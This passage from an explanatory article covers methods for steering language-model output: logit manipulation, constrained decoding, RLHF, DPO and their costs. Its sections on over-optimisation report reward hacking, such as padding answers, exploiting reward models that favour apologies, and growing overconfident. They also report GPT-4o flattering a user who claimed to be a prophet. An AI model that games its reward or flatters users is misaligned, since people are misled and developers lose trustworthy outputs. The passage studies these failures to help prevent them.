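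The formula is similar to GeDi's but changes the probabilities more. If the expert and anti-expert give "delicious" the same 1.8% and 0.2%, its ratio is 9. Suppose the ratio is 1 for "fine" and 1/9 for "awful". A strength of 1 then changes the probabilities of "delicious", "fine" and "awful" from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01, whereas the Bayes form gave "delicious" only 0.39. A classifier's estimate can't exceed 1, so at $w = 1$ a token can gain at most a factor of two over a neutral one, but a ratio has no upper limit. This makes it important to keep out tokens that don't fit, so Liu and colleagues first drop every token outside the writing model's own most probable ones.

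For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert on about 4,000 film reviews each, then steered GPT-2 Large on openings that it continued positively about half the time without steering. At a steering strength of 3.2, a classifier labelled 94% of the continuations positive, while perplexity rose from 29 to 46. The classifier was trained on the same collection of reviews as the experts, so 94% may be an overestimate. The human evaluation is better evidence. When the task was to continue a positive opening negatively, crowd workers preferred DExperts to the unsteered model and three of the four rival systems in 62–78% of comparisons. GeDi, the fourth, came close on sentiment but produced less fluent and less relevant text.

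Liu and colleagues also varied the strength and found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency. They chose 3.2 because beyond it each gain in sentiment came with a larger loss of fluency, as in the soup example. Steering towards negative text was easier than towards positive text, and the ratings for GeDi show a similar tendency. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse.

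An anti-expert alone is much weaker. When Liu and colleagues steered only away from negative text, 61% of continuations were positive after neutral openings, but only 4% were positive after openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively. An anti-expert alone was enough, however, to beat the earlier methods at avoiding toxic language.

Changing token scores, even strongly, can fail to change the meaning of a sentence. When Liu and colleagues used DExperts to write a negative version of "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn," it replaced "yarn" with "rotten cereal". The new words are unpleasant, but the sentence still expresses a love of cats.

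### Changing the activations: PPLM

The oldest of these four systems, PPLM, is only loosely a form of logit manipulation, because it changes the network's internal activations and lets the logits follow. As *Plug and Play Language Models* describes it, the program repeats these steps for every token:

1. Run the model, and let an attribute model score how well the result matches the attribute.
2. Calculate how a small change to the stored activations for the earlier text would raise that score. This direction of change is the gradient.
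3. Change the activations in that direction, usually three to ten times.
4. Compute new logits from the changed activations and pick a token.

In simplified form, the update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \nabla_{\Delta H} \log P(a \mid H + \Delta H)$$

where $H$ stands for the stored activations, $\Delta H$ for the change and $\alpha$ for the size of each step. Left alone, this soon produces nonsense that scores well. PPLM therefore adds a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities far from the original ones, and it also mixes the new probabilities with the old before picking a token.

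PPLM's attribute model can be a list of words, which needs no training, or a single-layer classifier. Even with a list, PPLM tends to produce related words that aren't on it. The method changes the network's activations, which affects everything computed from them, while a logit bias changes only the scores of the chosen tokens.

In the original tests with GPT-2 Medium, human annotators judged 11.1% of unsteered texts and 46.9% of steered ones to be on topic. For sentiment, steering raised the share with the right attribute from 19.3% to 39.6% but lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. (The unsteered share is below half because annotators could also answer "neither".) Sampling several unsteered texts and keeping the one that the attribute model scored highest worked about as well for sentiment, at 41.5%, and the texts were more fluent, at 3.65. For topics, this selection raised the share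 only to 15.8%, presumably because the unsteered model seldom produces an on-topic text to choose. Changing the activations and then selecting among the results raised the sentiment share to 73.7%.

The later systems soon outperformed PPLM. In Yang and Klein's comparison, crowd workers judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, with similar fluency. GeDi generated text more than 30 times as fast as PPLM.

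### Long texts and several attributes

Most of these tests used short texts, of at most 20 tokens in the case of DExperts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, tested longer ones with Air-Decoding, a descendant of GeDi that also relies on an attribute prefix at the start of the input. In texts of 256 tokens, the second half had the right sentiment 91.8% of the time. In texts of 512 tokens, this fell to 74.9%, although the first half still scored 92.5%. They attribute the drop to the way a network divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens so far. If every token got an equal share, a prefix of 10 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a text of 100 tokens and 1% in a text of 1,000. Measured attention to the prefix fell in roughly this way. The same thing can happen to a written instruction at the top of a prompt.

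Controlling several attributes at once is harder still. FUDGE adds the logarithms of several classifiers' estimates, which is correct only if the attributes are independent. *C³TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes one model per attribute and multiplies the models' token probabilities, each raised to a weight. The user's chosen weights, such as 0.5 for love, 0.3 for courage and 0.2 for formality, add to 1, so the result is a compromise between the models. Li and colleagues found that a single pass often missed some of the targets, and they follow it with rounds of prompted rewriting. In their view, earlier methods of this kind often damage fluency and coherence. Liang and colleagues also list reduced fluency among the field's open problems.

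### Forbidding tokens to guarantee a format

For some hard attributes, a program can judge an unfinished text with certainty. A formal grammar defines which texts are valid, and at each step the program can work out which tokens could still lead to one. Grammar-constrained decoding sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

$$P_G(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed after } x_{<t}]$$

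The last factor is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for forbidden ones. The most common use is producing JSON, a format of labelled fields that other programs can read. If a field called "sentiment" may contain only "happy" or "sad", the model can't write anything else there, and this requires no extra training.

The guarantee of correctly formatted output depends on the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on 10,000 real format descriptions and found gaps in what they support. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) turned on format enforcement for three commercial models. The share of valid JSON rose by about 10 percentage points for two of them but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4.

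A subtler problem is that the rule checks only the next token. Suppose a model has to label a story "happy" or "sad". It gives the token "happ" a probability of 0.6, but after "happ" it would almost always write "Happily, I can help" and would complete the word "happy" only 1% of the time. It gives "sad" 0.3. The program allows both tokens, so "happ" now has a probability of 0.67, and the only token allowed after it is "y". The label is therefore "happy" two times out of three, although the model originally gave "sad" 50 times the probability of "happy". *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that try to correct this by estimating which beginnings lead to probable valid endings. An exact correction would take far too much computing.

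Researchers disagree about how much this harms answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats can hinder reasoning but sometimes help when the task is to pick from a fixed set of answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. These models may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid format can interfere with this, so that they produce valid JSON containing a wrong answer.

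Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models questions in mathematics, science and logic, and requested answers in one of four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by forbidding tokens lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Asking for documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format, also lowered the scores an LLM judge gave the writing, even after the researchers removed the formatting commands. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when only asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did far worse when forced to use a format other than JSON. Under one such format, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to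 solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

The latest work, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), defends enforcement by proving that it can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is allowed. At each step the program divides the probability of the correct token by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1, so the result can only rise or stay the same. But the theorem holds even when enforcement makes a wrong answer that the model would hardly ever have given more likely than the correct one. In the example above, enforcement raises the probability of "sad", the correct answer, from 0.30 to 0.33, and that of "happy" from 0.006 to 0.67.

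In experiments with open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement maintained or improved accuracy. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also rule out impossible answers. For example, when the model had to join the last letters of four names, the program allowed only four-letter answers. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" had mixed effects, and it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

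Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format, so enforcing the format can raise scores by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues look for the correct answer even in badly formatted text, so their scores reflect only the harm enforcement does. Nguyen's scoring suits cases where software has to read the output, while Lee's suits cases where the reader is a person who can overlook a missing bracket. Both groups attribute most of the loss to asking for a format and relatively little to forbidding tokens.

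They also agree on a remedy: let the model reason in ordinary text before formatting the answer. When Lee and colleagues used a second call to the model for the formatting, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Another version lets the model reason freely and forbids tokens only once it reaches the final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

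## How does training on a reward steer the text?

Reward-based fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that its next-token scores already favour the attribute. Unlike logit manipulation, it doesn't need to adjust the scores every time the model writes, and no classifier has to run during generation.

The standard procedure, RLHF, starts with supervised fine-tuning, then trains a reward model, and then applies reinforcement learning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts, and OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in much the same way.

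### From example texts to a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes sad stories. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects sad stories and trains the model to predict each next token in them. This teaches the model what such a story looks like. However, Stiennon and colleagues point out that this training treats a harmless choice between synonyms much like a serious error, such as an invented fact, and that the model learns to imitate the weak examples along with the good ones. The training also includes no examples of text the model should avoid.

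Next, the developer samples several stories for each prompt and asks people to choose between them in pairs. If the question is "Which is sadder?", a badly written story can win on sadness alone, whereas "Which is the better sad story?" also covers quality. In earlier work, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely, and these labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

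People can't judge every text the model will write during training, so a reward model has to extend their choices to new texts. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that produces a single score. For each pair, training minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that people choose the first text. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen story scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so badly misranked pairs change the weights most. The scores have no natural zero because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

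A reward model can detect fine distinctions. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But it also favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred that version 76% of the time.

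Some attributes don't need this work. An existing sentiment classifier can supply the reward for positive reviews, and Castricato and colleagues took their reward from a model trained on critiques of stories.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the last stage, the model learns from its own texts. The program repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a text for a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the finished text.
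3. The program subtracts a penalty if the model has become much more likely to write this text than it was at the start.
4. If the result is better than expected, the program adjusts the weights to make the text's tokens more probable. If it is worse, it makes them less probable.

Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains another network to predict the expected score and limits how far one update can move the probabilities. A newer algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several texts for the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score.

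With the penalty, the reward for a text $y$ is

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the text's probability under the model in training, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a text that has become 20 times as probable loses 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the model's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it: it discourages the model from writing the same thing every time, and it keeps the texts similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

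### The distribution that training aims at

For a given prompt, training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

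$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

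The formula reproduces the soup example. The starting probabilities of "delicious", "fine" and "awful" were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the classifier's estimates were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the estimate, the three rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is the estimate raised to the power $1/\beta$, so $1/\beta$ equals the steering strength $w$. With $\beta = 1$, the new probabilities are 0.39, 0.54 and 0.07, as for $w = 1$. With $\beta = 1/3$, they are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.00, as for $w = 3$.

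This is the best compromise for $\beta = 1$, with $J = -0.78$. Leaving the probabilities alone gives $J = -1.06$. Always writing "delicious" earns the highest reward but also a large penalty, which gives $J = -1.71$.

Without the penalty, the model would get the highest reward by always writing "delicious". Korbak and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent such repetition, because a model trained only to maximise it would write the single best sad story again and again.

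### Why whole texts are different

Training and logit manipulation target the same probabilities for a single token at any strength. For longer texts, their targets match exactly only if the strength is 1 and the classifier scores unfinished texts perfectly. At other strengths they differ, because training raises the classifier's probability for each finished text to the power of the strength, while logit manipulation raises the average of those probabilities over possible endings to that power.

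Suppose "The soup was fine" always leads to a lukewarm review that has a 50% chance of being positive, while "The soup was unbelievable" leads to a rave half the time and a complaint the other half. A good classifier gives both openings an estimate of 0.5, so logit manipulation with $w = 3$ multiplies the probability of each by 0.125. Training with $\beta = 1/3$ also multiplies the probability of the lukewarm reviews by 0.125, but it multiplies that of the raves by 1 and that of the complaints by 0, which averages 0.5 for "unbelievable". The trained model should therefore favour "unbelievable" over "fine" four times as strongly as logit manipulation does, and then continue with a rave.

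In practice, training only approximates its target. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a reward that defines the wrong target and training that fails to reach the right one. The strength of the steering is also fixed once training ends, whereas a program that manipulates logits can change $w$ for each request.

### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the formula for the optimum backwards. If a trained model is optimal for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward, apart from the constant $\beta \log Z$. Putting this implied reward into the loss for pairs cancels the constant:

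$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen text and $y_r$ the rejected one. In the soup example with $\beta = 1$, training raised the probability of "delicious" by a factor of 1.96 and that of "fine" by a factor of 1.09. The logarithms of these factors differ by 0.59, as do the two rewards.

DPO therefore needs only a fixed collection of pairs and ordinary gradient training. One weakness is that the loss can fall even when the chosen text becomes less probable, as long as the rejected text's probability falls faster, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. The lost probability goes to other texts, possibly ones that nobody has judged.

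### Training on texts labelled by reward

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a reward with little more than the usual next-token training. The model writes many texts, a scorer rates them, and the program sorts them by score into five equal groups. The program puts each group's label in front of its texts, as CTRL did with its control codes. The model then learns to predict each text from its label, with a KL penalty to keep it near the starting model. The program gives the model the best group's label to generate the next batch, and users do the same after training.

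Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 Large, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They used openings that the original model always continued negatively. DExperts, which manipulates logits, produced positive continuations 36% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO and 47% for Quark, which both train the model. Perplexity was about 15 for the two trained models, 26 for DExperts and 11 for the original model, so training reduced fluency less than logit manipulation did.

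The same classifier supplied the reward and the test scores, which favours the trained models. But human judges also preferred Quark, rating its texts more positive than those of DExperts in 32% of comparisons and less positive in 18%. Against PPO, the figures were 16% and 6%, so most pairs had no clear winner.

### Rewards that a program can check

For countable attributes, a program can replace the reward model. For example, it could give 1 point to a text that contains the three keywords and has more than 30 sentences, and 0 to any other. Suppose the starting model meets these conditions 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum multiplies the weight of every passing text by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises the success rate to 97%.

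Texts that pass the check keep their relative probabilities, which avoids the distortion of forbidding tokens one at a time. In the earlier example, a model that strongly favoured the label "sad" wrote "happy" two times out of three because it had started on the wrong token. Training on a checked reward aims at "sad" 98% of the time, but it gives no guarantee, and some texts will still fail.

This kind of training can work well, as the IFEval results showed, but it has gaps. If none of the model's attempts pass, they all get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The reward also covers only what the program checks. An essay that lists its three keywords in a meaningless last line gets the full reward, unless the developer adds a second score for quality.

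### When scores rise and quality falls

Over-optimisation is the main failure of reward-based fine-tuning: the score keeps rising while the texts get worse. A small calculation shows how this happens. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs. It writes a good one and a mediocre one 49% of the time each, and a bad one 2% of the time, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Imagine that these are café reviews, that the bad one is a string of praise words, and that a flawed reward model scores them 1, 0 and 1.5. The optimum for different penalties is then:

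| Penalty $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Praise words | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 70% | 26% | 5% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 1% | 23% | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 1.43 | 0.47 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre reviews with good ones. Once few mediocre reviews are left, it replaces good reviews with strings of praise. Testing the reward model on the untrained model's texts would hardly reveal that it overrates such strings, because 98% of those texts are reviews that it ranks correctly.

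Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern when people judged the text. They trained summarisers with a range of penalties and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less, until higher predicted preference went with worse summaries.

Mapping such curves with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled pairs of texts, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and GPT-3 models trained on the smaller models' scores. The large model's score followed the curve

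$$R(d) = d\,(c - k \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $c$ and $k$ are constants that depend on the set-up. The curve peaks where $\log d = c/k - 1$ and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher peaks, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped at all. A stronger KL penalty worked like stopping the training earlier. It did not raise the quality at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

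DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same curve for DPO and similar methods. Selection and prompt optimisation are vulnerable too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a case in which a rewritten prompt raised an explanation-quality score from 23% to 80% by getting the model to copy the expected wording, without making it any more precise at finding defects.

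How far can a developer safely go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger one risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes some of the data. The logarithm also means that extra comparisons bring quickly diminishing returns. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but a plain logarithm fitted some of them about equally well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the human judges, and Aouad and colleagues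 simulated the effect of training by selecting and reweighting texts.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that it depends on whether the reward model's errors favour texts that the language model can learn to write. A reward model that scores every text one point too high, for example, does no harm because it still ranks them correctly. Depending on the errors, quality may rise throughout training, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

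Training on a reward can raise the reward while making answers less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a model's legal answers longer, with more citations and jargon. The reward rose, but on 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

### Length and other shortcuts

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the developer didn't intend. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. Flattery is a more familiar example. In April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that preference data can reinforce such replies when raters value support over accuracy.

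The best-documented shortcut is length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with text length. Reinforcement learning can exploit this correlation by making answers much longer. When *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the model's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, so this kind of training works against a request for a short sad story.

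One remedy is to rescale the rewards during training so that length no longer increases the reward. With this change, the same model's answers averaged 1,178 tokens and its benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Correcting the reward model beforehand seems less reliable. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that such corrections often failed once training began, so the Chinese model's developers monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model whenever texts started getting longer without good reason.

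Changing a reward to correct one unwanted behavior can encourage another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a reward with a deduction for every token. Answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the deduction had neither effect. A likely reason is that caveats make answers longer, so the deduction discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers highly.

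Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have concluded that the correction had worked. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in texts produced after optimisation, along with correctness.

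Developers can also ask people to choose between the trained model's texts and retrain the reward model on these new choices. In the table above, this would mean showing people the strings of praise words once they become common. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Loss of diversity

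Someone who asks for ten sad stories usually wants ten different ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed diversity through the training of Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers publish a version after each stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

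| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Checked rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Checked rewards only | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Much of the loss thus came from imitation, before any training on preferences or rewards. The Think version learned from examples written by only two other models, which probably explains its steep early drop.

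In story writing, both finished versions lost 63% of their diversity, but an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Their vocabulary became more varied, so the sameness was in the content, and counting repeated words would not have revealed it. The versions trained only on checked rewards kept all their diversity, but their stories were no better than the base model's, as expected, since no reward concerned stories.

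The KL penalty is meant to protect diversity, but it does so only in a narrow sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the optimum, every output the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero, though that probability can be tiny. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that with a weak penalty the optimum itself has little diversity. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a text's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Two texts with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so a good story that the starting model rarely wrote stays rare. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the rewards of good but improbable texts until they are as likely as the common ones, which improved both quality and diversity in their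 experiments.

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the model can't match the ideal distribution exactly, a weak penalty favours whatever passes most reliably, which may be a narrow set of texts.

Disagreement between raters gets lost in a similar way. Suppose 60% of raters prefer sad stories with a hopeful last line and 40% prefer them bleak, and the starting model writes both equally often. The reward gap that fits these choices is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model writes hopeful endings $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as often as bleak ones, so 98% of the stories end with hope. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes splitting the KL penalty into two separately adjustable parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. This produced more varied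 text of similar quality.

Supervised fine-tuning can also repair some of the damage it causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can be either more or less varied than the texts it is meant to resemble, depending on the model and the data, and that further fine-tuning brought it closer to the variety of those texts in both cases. For sad stories, this would require a collection of examples as varied as the developer wants the output to be.

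## What does each method cost in labour, data, computing and access?

Some work, such as labelling examples, is needed only once for each attribute, while other work, such as processing a long prompt, is repeated for every text generated.

| Method | Paid once per attribute | Paid on every text | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Writing and testing the prompt | Processing the prompt's tokens | Text input only |
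| Logit manipulation | Labelled texts and a trained classifier or helper model | Running the classifier or helper at each token | Next-token scores |
| Reward-based fine-tuning | Preference labels, a reward model and the training itself | Nothing beyond ordinary generation | The weights, or a tuning service |

One round of training can also cover many attributes. General instruction-following training does this, and the developer spreads the cost over all its customers.

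### What InstructGPT took

OpenAI's 2022 figures for InstructGPT are a useful historical reference, though they cover general instruction-following rather than control of a single attribute. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example responses. For the reward model, contractors ranked the model's outputs for 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs.

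Ranking several responses produces more comparisons per prompt than choosing between two. Contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which implies 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs provide less information than the same number of separate judgements, because a contractor's mistake about one response affects several pairs.

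Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons for a single task, summarising, which is closer to the scale of one attribute. Labelling took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for their model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

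OpenAI measured InstructGPT's computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a million billion calculations per second for a day. For the version with 175 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reward training took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Reward training needed about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, partly because the model has to write new texts during reinforcement learning and other networks have to score them. OpenAI used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, which saved a lot of computing and trained more stably than a larger one.

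These figures leave out failed attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that working out a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the final few runs. If that was true of InstructGPT, the project took between 600 and 6,000 petaflop/s-days in total, and the upper figure is more than GPT-3's pretraining took. Final runs have also grown. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days. Controlling one attribute of a small model's text takes far less computing, but a developer should still plan for several runs.

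### What a preference label costs now

OpenAI did not disclose what it paid InstructGPT's contractors, and published prices for preference labels vary widely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building better reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Its annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. At those prices, labour on the five-minute pairs cost at most $8.40 per hour, which may explain much of the difference from the textbook's figure.

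An AI label costs less than a cent. To get one, the developer gives a language model the prompt, two texts marked A and B, and a criterion such as "Which is the better sad story?" Early systems compared the model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B", while newer ones usually let the model reason before it answers. Relabelling all of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons would cost:

| Source of labels | Price per label | 64,832 labels |
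|---|---|---|
| People, at the textbook's prices | $1 to $10 | $65,000 to $650,000 |
| People, at Skywork's prices | $0.10 to $0.70 | $6,500 to $45,000 |
| A language model | under $0.01 | under $650 |

Buying human labels also takes time and management. The textbook describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. The supplier typically delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the customer usually discards more of the early batches than of the later ones because the instructions are still changing. If the team isn't ready to train on the data as it arrives, much of it may become stale, since the labels concern texts from an older version of the model.

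Some early studies concluded that AI labels can replace human ones, especially when the only test was ordinary chat. Later work, as the textbook summarises it, finds that a mixture is best on a wider range of tests, with people labelling the hard cases and a model labelling the rest. If a developer has 10,000 pairs of stories and people label the hardest 1,000 at $1 per pair, while a model labels the others at about $0.01 per pair, the total is about $1,090, compared with $10,000 for human labels throughout. The leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though they publish little that would let outsiders check how much it helps.

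The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. Paying for more labels can reduce the noise. If each rater picks the sadder story 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five raters is right 84% of the time, at five times the price. Asking the same language model five times helps much less if it always mistakes tears for sadness. Language models also tend to rate their own writing higher, so using one model both to write the stories and to judge them is risky.

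For an attribute such as sadness, it is sensible to have people label a few hundred pairs and check how often the AI judge agrees with them before buying tens of thousands of its labels. If the disagreements look random, the cheap labels are probably good enough. If the judge always picks the longer story or the one about a funeral when it disagrees with people, buying more of its labels won't help.

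*Skywork-Reward-V2* is evidence that checking data matters more than adding volume. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement. The reward models improved steadily when people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and a program curated tens of millions more. The biggest gains came in the automatic stage, so the value of the human work presumably lay in guiding that stage. The scale of the human work is unclear, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, and 500,000 would take more than three years at that pace.

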